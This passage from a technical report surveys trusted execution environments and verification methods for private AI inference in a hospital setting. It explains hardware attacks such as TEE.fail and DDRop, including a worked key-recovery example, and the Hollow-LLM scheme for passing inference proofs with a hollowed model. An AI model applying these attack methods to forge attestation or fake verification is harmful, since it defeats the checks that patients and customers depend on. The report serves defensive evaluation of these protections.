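Intel excludes cache side channels from TDX's threat model and leaves them to developers. It has made some of them harder to exploit, for example by keeping the page tables away from the host, but Hornetz and colleagues bypassed this protection with the page-blocking function. They also wrote a *data-oblivious* tokenizer, which accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the text, and found the slowdown acceptable. The serving program would still have to include such a tokenizer, and the hospital's auditor should check that it does. This would protect the prompt during tokenization but not in other parts of the program that handle it. Removing the side channels altogether would require hardware changes.

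Chip makers do take responsibility when a processor breaks its own isolation rules. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors, exploits the way the cache uses a short hash of an address to guess where data is. An attacker who controls the host picks an address whose hash matches that of a protected address, and the processor briefly returns the data stored at the protected one. The researchers used this to extract data from SEV-SNP virtual machines, and AMD listed the flaw in the public catalogue as CVE-2026-40671.

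*Mior* (2026) also breaks SEV-SNP using only software. The attacker changes the processor's internal routing so that, during start-up, the security processor writes to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The start-up checks pass, but critical protections that depend on the reverse map table are never in place. A malicious hypervisor can then read the hospital's records or forge an attestation report. Firmware updates can often repair flaws in start-up routines.

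*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software attack on AMD's 2021 EPYC Milan processors that extracts the seed from which the chip derives its signing key, the VCEK. With the seed, an attacker can derive the VCEK for any firmware version and make a machine with old firmware appear updated. A patch could stop attackers from extracting the seed this way, but it could not change a seed they had already copied.

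### Three attacks on the memory bus

An *interposer* is a device between the processor and its memory that observes or alters the traffic. Such a setup cost around $170,000 in earlier work, according to Chuang and colleagues. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that cost far less.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | Time or access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September) | Intel SGX on DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | An attestation key, and forged reports that Intel's verification software accepted |
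| Battering RAM (September) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Reading and writing of memory that SGX protects, and replay of old encrypted data |
| TEE.fail (October) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | The key that certifies an Intel machine's reports, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

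WireTap and TEE.fail, both from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observe traffic on the memory bus. Battering RAM, which KU Leuven developed with the University of Birmingham, tampers with that traffic using an interposer that behaves normally while the machine starts and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

The type of memory matters because older servers use DDR4. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, TEE.fail was the first of the three attacks to work against TDX and the newest version of SEV-SNP. Nvidia's confidential GPUs depend on these technologies, so the attack affected AI services too.

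### From repeated ciphertext to an attestation key

TEE.fail works because server memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues observed the memory bus while Intel's software generated a signature.

A signing program of this kind picks a secret random number *k* for each signature. It processes *k* a few bits at a time, and for each group of bits it fetches an entry from a table that it prepared in advance. The observer compiles a dictionary of the ciphertexts that belong to the entries, and then watches which ones appear. With groups of two bits, the dictionary might be:

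| Bits of *k* | Ciphertext |
|---|---|
| 00 | 05 |
| 01 | 7a |
| 10 | c8 |
| 11 | e1 |

If the observer sees c8 and then e1, *k* is 1011 in binary, or 11.

The private key *s* follows from *k* by simple algebra. The published signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *v*. If *h* is the hash of the signed message, then

v = (h + r·s) / k, and therefore s = (v·k − h) / r

With *h* = 7, *r* = 3 and *v* = 2, the private key is (2 × 11 − 7) / 3 = 5. Real signatures use the remainders of very large numbers, but the rearrangement is the same. Chuang and colleagues obtained an Intel key by watching only one signature.

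The usual defence against side channels, writing signing code that takes the same time and uses the same memory addresses whatever the key, does not prevent this. The researchers extracted keys from such code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor. AMD's ciphertext hiding was available on this processor, but it hides ciphertext only from the hypervisor, not from someone reading the memory bus.

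### What one stolen key can forge

TEE.fail extracts the PCK from Intel machines, the key that certifies the key used to sign attestation reports. A thief who has the PCK can make a new attestation key, certify it and sign any report on any computer, including one with the measurements that the hospital expects. Every signature in the chain is valid, up to Intel's root key. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed with Intel's best status, "UpToDate".

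The thief can fake a confidential GPU without attacking one. The hospital relies on the main processor's report to show that approved software has checked the GPU, and the thief can now forge that report. Chuang and colleagues took an Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it as their own. They then ran a language model interface without any TEE protection, and it passed Nvidia's attestation. In the hospital's project, a server like this could obtain the key to the developer's weights and then receive patient records, and its owner could read all of it in memory.

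The thief can take the key from a machine bought second-hand without breaking into the hospital's provider. The thief still has to receive the hospital's connection, either by diverting it or by being the provider.

Protecting the attestation keys would not be enough either. Secret, a blockchain for private contracts, shares one master key among the enclaves of all its validators. Chuang and colleagues read a key directly from one enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without forging a report. This exposed the contracts on the whole network. Any service that copies one secret to many machines has the same weakness, because an attacker needs to breach only the least protected machine.

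### Out of scope and beyond repair

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, declining to issue a CVE and advising customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

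Microcode updates cannot change the encryption engine, but Intel recommends the optional checksum mode that recent Xeon processors offer. The checksum helps against attacks that redirect addresses, like Battering RAM, but not against TEE.fail, which works without altering anything.

A later attack showed that the checksum does not reveal when a write to memory has been discarded. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer for DDR5 servers, built from $159 of parts, that discards selected writes. Suppose a patient withdraws consent and the program overwrites "yes" with "no". If the interposer discards that write, the program later reads "yes", correctly encrypted, and the processor detects no error. TEE.fail had to slow down the memory bus, which somebody might have noticed, but DDRop runs at full speed.

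On TDX, the attacker discards the writes that should clear a new page table, so the table keeps old contents that the attacker has chosen. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in memory. The results depend on the server's mode:

| Result | Default mode | Mode with checksums |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copying its memory in readable form | Yes | No |
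| Giving the attacker's own virtual machine the launch measurement of an approved program | Yes | Yes |

Each attempt to switch on debug mode has a 50% chance of success. After copying the memory, the attacker restores the original data, so the victim sees no sign of the attack and its attestation report stays the same. Forging a measurement this way doesn't require a stolen key, because the genuine TDX module signs the false value. A hospital that requires the stronger mode therefore protects its running virtual machine from the first attack but could still send its next record to an impostor.

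Newer Intel and AMD server chips still lack the replay protection of early SGX, as De Meulemeester and colleagues confirmed. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a robust hardware fix as unrealistic in 2026. Intel's announced plans do not obviously change that. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that TDX will gain trusted connections to devices and quantum-resistant cryptography, but neither feature would let a processor check whether the data in its memory is current.

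The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to build open hardware designed to resist physical attacks. One of its projects is a four-year programme to develop a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations.

### Do guards solve the problem?

The chip makers' answer assumes that the server is in a guarded building, which is a serious defence. The engineer at Ritual says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. A stranger cannot walk in and attach a device to a server. An employee would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live machine and remove it again, and several people might notice.

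Chuang and colleagues reply that many applications use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. The guards work for the cloud company, so they do not protect the hospital if that company wants the records. They are also a weaker defence against an insider, who would need only one brief visit to install De Meulemeester and colleagues' device and could do the rest in software. A supplier could also plant an interposer before the server arrives.

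Both sides are right about different customers. A large cloud company would risk its whole business by attacking one hospital, and its guards make an attack by a rogue technician difficult. For the hospital, a TEE in that company's data center is a real improvement on an ordinary server. A TEE gives much weaker protection on a *permissionless* network, which accepts any machine that produces a valid report, because the person with the most to gain from an attack may have the server at home. BuilderNet, a system for assembling blocks of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, runs on TDX, and Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit from seeing other people's transactions early.

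### Proving who holds the machine

A hospital that relies on guards needs to know that its server is behind them, but an attestation report does not show where the server is. The processor can hash the software it loads but cannot detect its own location. Its certificate shows that Intel or AMD made the chip, but not who has it now. Google, for example, publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. The engineer at Ritual points out that anyone can run this firmware on a TDX machine in a basement and get a report that looks just like one from Google's data centre.

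A *custody endorsement* fills this gap with signed evidence of who physically controls the machine. The simplest form is an allow-list of processors. Each Intel machine has its own certificate, so a report forged with a key from a machine in someone's garage can still be traced to that machine. A verifier that accepts only processors in known data centres will reject it. The thief would need a key from a listed machine, which is in a guarded data centre. Somebody has to update the list as servers are added or removed.

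Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let operators do this in a standard way. The operator signs the identifier of each processor it controls, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report. If someone steals a machine's key, the operator can reset the machine, which gives it a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless. Any hosting company could sign endorsements, not just the largest clouds. But in the first half of 2026 Intel had not released the tools, and operators would have had to deliver the endorsement separately from the report. AMD had not announced an equivalent.

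*Proof of Cloud* is an alliance that does not depend on the operator's signature. At its first level, people inspect a particular machine and confirm which provider controls it. This is slow, because somebody has to check every processor, and the alliance's planned public register could not yet be searched. A second level would replace the witnesses with cryptographic evidence, using a design from *Proof of Cloud* (2025) that links the processor's report to a TPM. A third would monitor machines continuously. Neither was in operation when the engineer at Ritual compared the main providers:

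| Provider | Evidence of custody | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nitro Enclaves) | Amazon signs the attestation report | The hardware does not encrypt memory against Amazon |
| Microsoft Azure | A virtual TPM signs with a key that Microsoft has certified | The processor measures a layer of Microsoft software, and outsiders cannot match the running copy to its published source |
| Google Cloud | None for ordinary confidential virtual machines. Google signs a token for its Confidential Space service | Confidential Space runs only containers |
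| OVH and OpenMetal | None | A report looks the same as one from a garage |
| Phala | Witnesses from Proof of Cloud | The scheme is at an early stage |

Google was reportedly working on a way to tie reports to its own machines. The engineer at Ritual thinks Google would have the best combination of any large cloud if it adopted Intel's standard, because its customers already receive Intel's report without a proprietary layer around it.

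One reader objected that the essay first explains why nobody should trust TEEs and then recommends trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The engineer answered that today's TEEs fail when an attacker has physical possession of the machine, and that an endorsement shows who has possession. This is a fair answer for a hospital that fears a stranger running a server in a garage, but it does not help one that fears the cloud company, because the endorsement only confirms that the company has the machine.

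### When a government demands access

A court or a security service can order a cloud company to cooperate. The company's guards would then let the attacker in, and a custody endorsement would still be accurate. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled physical access among the ways somebody could install their device, and KU Leuven's statement about Battering RAM also mentions government surveillance.

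A government may not need an interposer if it can work through the cloud company. The company controls the hypervisor, the network and often the firmware, so it could collect data entering or leaving the TEE. It could also supply forged hardware tables if the measurement leaves them out, as WhatsApp's did before the audit. This would attract less attention than opening a server, since one employee might be able to do it.

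The Ritual essay illustrates the danger with national security letters, demands from US agencies that usually forbid the company to tell its customer. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The example is imperfect because US law limits these letters to records such as subscriber and billing information. An agency that wanted the contents of a server's memory would need a stronger power, such as a court order. Such orders can also be secret, so the hospital might never learn of one.

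The essay next considers a government order to the chip maker, in a part it marks as speculative. Intel and AMD may keep the root secrets of the processors they sell, and a government could demand a particular machine's signing key. The essay names no case in which this has happened. It is not quite right to suggest that the operator's data and the maker's key would together be enough to decrypt everything, because a signing key does not decrypt memory. The processor creates the memory keys itself and replaces them. But the signing key would let a cooperating cloud company forge a report and pose as the TEE, and the hospital would then encrypt its next records to a key that the company holds.

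Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, has a more modest aim for confidential computing, "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". This may work where a company can refuse an order on the ground that it has no practical way to obey. The cheap interposers weaken that argument, because the company has the machine and can easily afford the parts for DDRop.

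Spreading the work over several countries does not protect the records if each server can read all of them, because a government needs to get into only one server and can choose which. Adding operators does make it harder to falsify an answer, because a single honest operator can notice that its result differs from the others.

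## Which other checks can replace a TEE or be combined with it?

An interposer or a secret court order can defeat a TEE while its attestation report stays valid, so a hospital may want evidence that does not depend on the hardware. Most alternatives provide either secrecy or evidence of which model ran, but not both, and those that require the least trust are usually the slowest.

### Proving the calculation

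A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For AI inference, the developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, such as a hash. It sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt. The hospital can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. It has to trust the cryptography and the proof software, but not a chip maker or a guarded building.

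To make a proof, the developer runs a whole-number version of the model and commits to a record of every intermediate result. The proof system turns the calculation into equations between polynomials, and testing an equation at one random point catches almost any error. For example, if the correct equation is (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 and a cheat claims that the right-hand side is x² + 3x + 1, the two sides are 36 and 41 at x = 5. They agree only at x = 0. The system in Solberg's *Sable* (2026) picks such points from about 2¹²⁴ values, so there is practically no chance that a false equation will hold at the point tested.

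These proofs have become much faster. Solberg compares Sable with zkLLM, from 2024, and with FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026:

| System | Model | GPU | Tokens processed | Proving time | Time per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13B | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | 392 ms | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401B | H100 | 24 prompts of 1,024 | 223 s | 9 ms | Yes |
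| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 23 ms | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 24 ms | No |

FlashProve is fast for such a large model partly because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. The time per token also makes FlashProve look faster than it is, because by default each proof covers a prompt of 1,024 tokens but checks only the single token that comes next. Each checked token therefore takes more than nine seconds of GPU time. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a proof still passes if somebody cuts the reply short.

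A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes about 50 times as long to produce as the tokens themselves. It is 135 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. However, Sable's proofs reveal values from the calculation, so they are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. Sable therefore suits auditors of public models better than the hospital's developer.

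Both systems also change the model. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5 32B picks a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions, and it scores 81.8% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. A developer has to serve this version to customers, because otherwise the developer could not prove the answers they received.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by recording ordinary inference and proving a random sample of its steps, with an allowance for rounding. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of success. But the default limit is half, so a provider that cheats on slightly less of the computation is within it. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 samples instead of 105, and the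 proof then requires about 6.6 times as much computation. Even with fewer samples than the default, a proof for a model of only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds on a GPU, and Song relies on proving about 1% of answers to keep the total computation acceptable.

Much faster checks are possible if the hospital accepts weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a zkLLM proof for Llama 2 7B takes 388 seconds. But checking one path can miss an error elsewhere, and the provider has to reveal the weights along that path.

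None of these proofs hides the patient's record from the provider, which has to read it to compute the answer. They can replace a TEE as evidence of which model ran, but the hospital would need something else to keep its records secret.

### A valid proof of a hollow model

A proof ties an answer to the committed weights, but it does not show that those weights amount to a large model. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, exploit this gap. Suppose the developer advertises a model with 80 layers and keeps its weights secret. Each layer of a language model adds its own result to its input:

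output = x + f(x) · W

If the matrix W contains only zeros, the layer outputs its input x unchanged. The developer could therefore take a 20-layer model, add 60 such layers, and commit to all 80. When a prompt arrives, the developer runs the 20 working layers and skips the rest. All the equations for an 80-layer model still hold, so the proof is valid even though the hospital is paying for a large model and getting answers from a small one.

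Gong and colleagues call these fillers "ghost weights". They also describe how to make a model look wider by using layers in which only a small part carries information. Neither method requires training or breaks the cryptography. The attack works only when the weights are secret, since anyone could spot the filler in a public model. It is most profitable when the developer has to prove only a few answers, because proving all 80 layers for every answer would probably take more compute than skipping 60 of them saves.

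Adding a TEE does not close this gap by itself, because a receipt with the hash of a hollow model would be just as genuine. The hospital mainly cares whether the diagnoses are good, so a test score tied to the same commitment, as in *Attestable Audits*, would be more useful to it than the number of layers. The auditor's program could also search the secret weights for layers that do nothing.

### Computing on data that the server cannot read

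*Homomorphic encryption* protects the record without special hardware. The hospital encrypts the record and keeps the key. The server performs the model's additions and multiplications on the ciphertext, and the hospital decrypts the result. Someone recording the server's memory bus would learn nothing about the patient, because the plaintext never reaches the server. The method is slow because every number becomes a much larger ciphertext and the server has to approximate steps that are not simple sums and products. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes it as often too slow for language models that must answer quickly. Encryption alone also does not show which model ran, since the server could apply a smaller model to the same ciphertext.

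*Multi-party computation* (MPC) splits each secret among several servers so that none of them can read it alone. Suppose a test result is 12 and the servers keep only the last two digits of every number. The hospital picks 57 at random for server A and gives server B 55, because 57 + 55 = 112, which ends in 12. To multiply the result by a weight of 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3, so server A gets 71 and server B gets 65. The hospital adds these to get 136 and keeps the last two digits, 36, which is 3 × 12. Each server receives only a random number, which reveals nothing about the test result on its own.

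This works as long as the operators do not combine their shares. If the weights are secret too, the developer can split them in the same way, but the servers then have to exchange messages each time they multiply two secrets. They also have to exchange messages for steps such as comparing two numbers. A language model needs many of these exchanges, so the delay depends heavily on the network between the servers. In the basic form, a server can also make the answer wrong by returning a wrong share, and preventing this takes extra checks.

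In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue that a method for private inference can also provide low-overhead verification. This is plausible because a provider that cannot read the prompts cannot pick out the test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

### Running the model again

The hospital could also pay a second provider to repeat the calculation. This is simple, costs about as much as the original inference, and works if at least one of the two providers is honest. But the second provider needs the patient's record and the weights, so both could leak from two places instead of one.

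Honest providers may also get different results, because computers round as they add and GPUs do not always add in the same order. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. Such a small difference can change a word in a model's output, and every later word may then change too. Verde addresses this by fixing the order of every operation, but Song reports that it slows inference on a single GPU by 58% to 98%. Allen and colleagues describe TAO, which instead lets GPUs run normally and accepts differences within a range measured for each type of operation.

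If the two results differ by more than rounding error, a referee has to decide which provider is right. Allen and colleagues describe how to do this without repeating the whole calculation. Both providers commit to their intermediate results, and the referee compares the ones at the halfway point. If these match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the remaining steps in this way. After 20 comparisons, a million steps are narrowed down to one, and the referee repeats only that step.

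A checker who has the model's weights can check an answer without generating it again. In *TOPLOC*, the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal values, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about eight kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. The checker feeds the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is much faster than producing it token by token, and compares the fingerprints. In the published tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms.

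Statistical tests of outputs, such as the one by Mei and colleagues, are cheaper still, but they cannot vouch for one particular diagnosis.

### A TEE that checks an ordinary GPU

Each of these methods can also make up for a weakness of TEEs, or a TEE can make the method cheaper. One combination uses the TEE of the main processor to check an ordinary GPU, so the cloud company does not need confidential GPUs. This is efficient because checking a matrix multiplication takes far less work than performing it. Suppose that the GPU multiplies two matrices:

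A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), claimed product C = (19 22; 43 50)

Suppose a TEE needs to check the claim that multiplying A = (1 2; 3 4) by B = (5 6; 7 8) gives C = (19 22; 43 50), where semicolons separate the rows. The TEE picks a random vector *r*, say (1, 1), and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. B*r* is (11, 15), and both sides equal (41, 93). If somebody had changed the 50 to 51, C*r* would be (41, 94) and the check would fail. The vector (1, 0) would have missed this change, so the TEE must keep its choice of vector secret until it has the result, and it may need to repeat the test. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the multiplication takes about 69 billion products, while one check takes about 50 million.

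Earlier systems left the other steps of the model to the TEE. This was slow for language models, because their attention mechanism, which relates the words of a prompt to one another, produces huge tables of numbers that had to be moved between the TEE and the GPU. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriAttn, which also moves these steps to the GPU and has the TEE check them. With models of 3 to 14 billion weights, VeriAttn was 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as the earlier approach at reading 6,000-token prompts and 3.9 to 5.4 times as fast at writing 10,000-token answers. It was about 100 times as fast as zkLLM.

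The hospital still has to trust the processor's TEE. VeriAttn protects only the correctness of the answer, because the cloud company can read the data on an ordinary GPU.

Other designs try to hide the data from the GPU with a *mask*. The TEE adds a random vector *m* to the data *x*, the GPU computes

W(x + m) = Wx + Wm

and the TEE subtracts W*m* to get the result. Computing W*m* takes as much work as computing W*x*, which would defeat the purpose, so many designs prepare a small set of masks in advance and mix them to make new ones. Saini and colleagues showed that this shortcut is insecure, because mixtures of a few fixed masks are not truly random. Somebody who controls the GPU can learn enough from repeated use to recover secret weights. A similar attack gets round systems that reuse prepared test values to check the GPU's work. The attacks assume a perfect TEE and scale to models with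 405 billion weights. Fresh masks would prevent them but would cost most of the speed that these designs gain, so a hospital should ask how a vendor's system generates its masks.

### Checking a sample afterwards

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) describes AFTune, which uses the TEE only for audits. The provider runs the model at full speed on ordinary hardware. It divides the layers into blocks, saves the values that pass from one block to the next, and sends the customer hashes of those values. Later the customer picks some blocks at random. A TEE on the provider's side loads only those blocks, repeats their calculations and compares the results, allowing for rounding, without revealing the weights to the customer.

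Suppose the model has 20 blocks and the provider falsifies the output of one. Checking four blocks catches this 20% of the time. If the provider does it in ten answers and the hospital audits them all, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Audits will therefore probably catch a provider that cheats routinely but miss one that alters a single diagnosis.

AFTune avoids the expense of running the whole model in a TEE, and a TEE on the main processor can hold a block. It can also check *fine-tuning*, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a customer's data. A hospital that pays for fine-tuning could confirm that the training used its records and the agreed settings. The hospital must still trust the TEE and the published hash of the original model. The audit also comes after the doctor has read the answer, and the provider has to store intermediate values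 that may reveal the patient's record, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of zero data retention.

### Accepting an answer until somebody objects

Optimistic TEE-Rollups, a design for blockchain networks by Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), assumes that a TEE can usually be trusted but may have been broken. A confidential GPU produces a signed answer, which the customer accepts immediately. Other operators can repeat the calculation and challenge the answer for a limited time. The network also requires a zero-knowledge proof at random, with a probability of at most about 1%. An operator who gave a wrong answer loses a deposit.

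Cheating does not pay if

(1 − p) · G < p · L

where *p* is the probability of getting caught, *G* is the gain from cheating, and *L* is the deposit. If a smaller model saves five cents per answer and the random proofs catch 1% of cheats, the deposit must exceed $4.95. The formula assumes that the operator wants money. A thief who can sell one celebrity's medical record for thousands of dollars would not worry about the deposit.

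Chan and colleagues report simulated results of 99% of the throughput of an ordinary service and an extra cost of $0.07 per query. The random proofs may cost more than that. The paper's formula adds *ρ* times the cost of a proof to each answer, so with Sable's overhead of about 50 times and a *ρ* of 1%, proofs would add half the cost of inference. The detailed procedure proves only one answer from each selected batch, which reduces the cost but also makes a particular false answer less likely to be checked. The TEE would also have to run the whole-number version of the model, or an honest answer could fail the proof.

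The main benefit is less delay, because the customer doesn't have to wait for a proof or for the challenge period to end. In return, the customer must trust either the hardware or at least one honest challenger. Challenges are not much use to the hospital, because challengers can repeat a calculation only if they have the patient's record and the weights, which the TEE is supposed to hide. A successful challenge also can't undo the leak of a record, though it can reverse a payment.

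### Why more operators help with one problem and worsen another

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that adding operators helps keep the answer correct, because one honest operator can expose a false one, but also puts the record's confidentiality at greater risk, because any operator can leak it.

Suppose that each operator has a 2% chance of turning dishonest in a given year, independently of the others:

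| Operators | Chance that all are dishonest and can agree on a false answer | Chance that at least one is dishonest and can leak the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| 5 | About 1 in 300 million | 9.6% |

In reality the operators are not independent. If all five use the same kind of processor, one flaw can break all five TEEs, so the protection against false answers is weaker than the table suggests.

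MPC instead strengthens secrecy, because a thief has to obtain shares from several operators rather than a complete record from one. Each operator could also keep its share in a TEE, forcing a thief to break several TEEs. According to the essay, MPC increases latency and network traffic and reduces throughput, which is a particular problem when the operators are in different countries. If the calculation needs every share, one operator's failure also stops the service.

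### Matching the check to the need

Today only a TEE that covers both the main processor and the GPU gives the hospital quick answers while hiding its records and the developer's weights from the cloud company. Physical attacks and side channels can still defeat such a TEE. An auditor of a public model has no secrets to protect and can wait, so a proof or a second run may be better. In the table, the provider is whoever runs the machine, and "no operator trust" means the mechanism works even if the provider is dishonest and has physical access.

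| Mechanism | Secret prompt | Secret weights | Right model | No operator trust | Low delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on processor and GPU | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the program checks the weights and signs the answer | No | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No, the provider reads it | Hidden from the customer only | Yes, but a secret model may be hollow | Yes, for correctness | No, minutes per proof |
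| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Hidden from the customer only | No | Yes, for secrecy | No |
| Multi-party computation | Yes, if the operators do not collude | Yes, on the same condition | Only with extra checks | Partly, the operators must not all collude | No |
| Re-execution | No | No, the second party needs them | Yes, if one party is honest | Partly, one party must be honest | Answer at once, check later |
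| Statistical tests of outputs | No | Hidden from the customer, but some tests need public weights | Probably, over many answers | Yes, but a provider can train a model to pass | Answer at once, check later |
| VeriAttn | No | Hidden from the customer only | Yes, if the TEE also checks the weights | No | Fairly low |
| AFTune | No | Hidden from the customer only | Probably, over many audits | No | Answer at once, check later |
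| Optimistic TEE-Rollups | Only without outside challengers | Only without outside challengers | Yes, if the TEE holds or somebody challenges | Partly, one challenger must be honest | Answer at once, final later |
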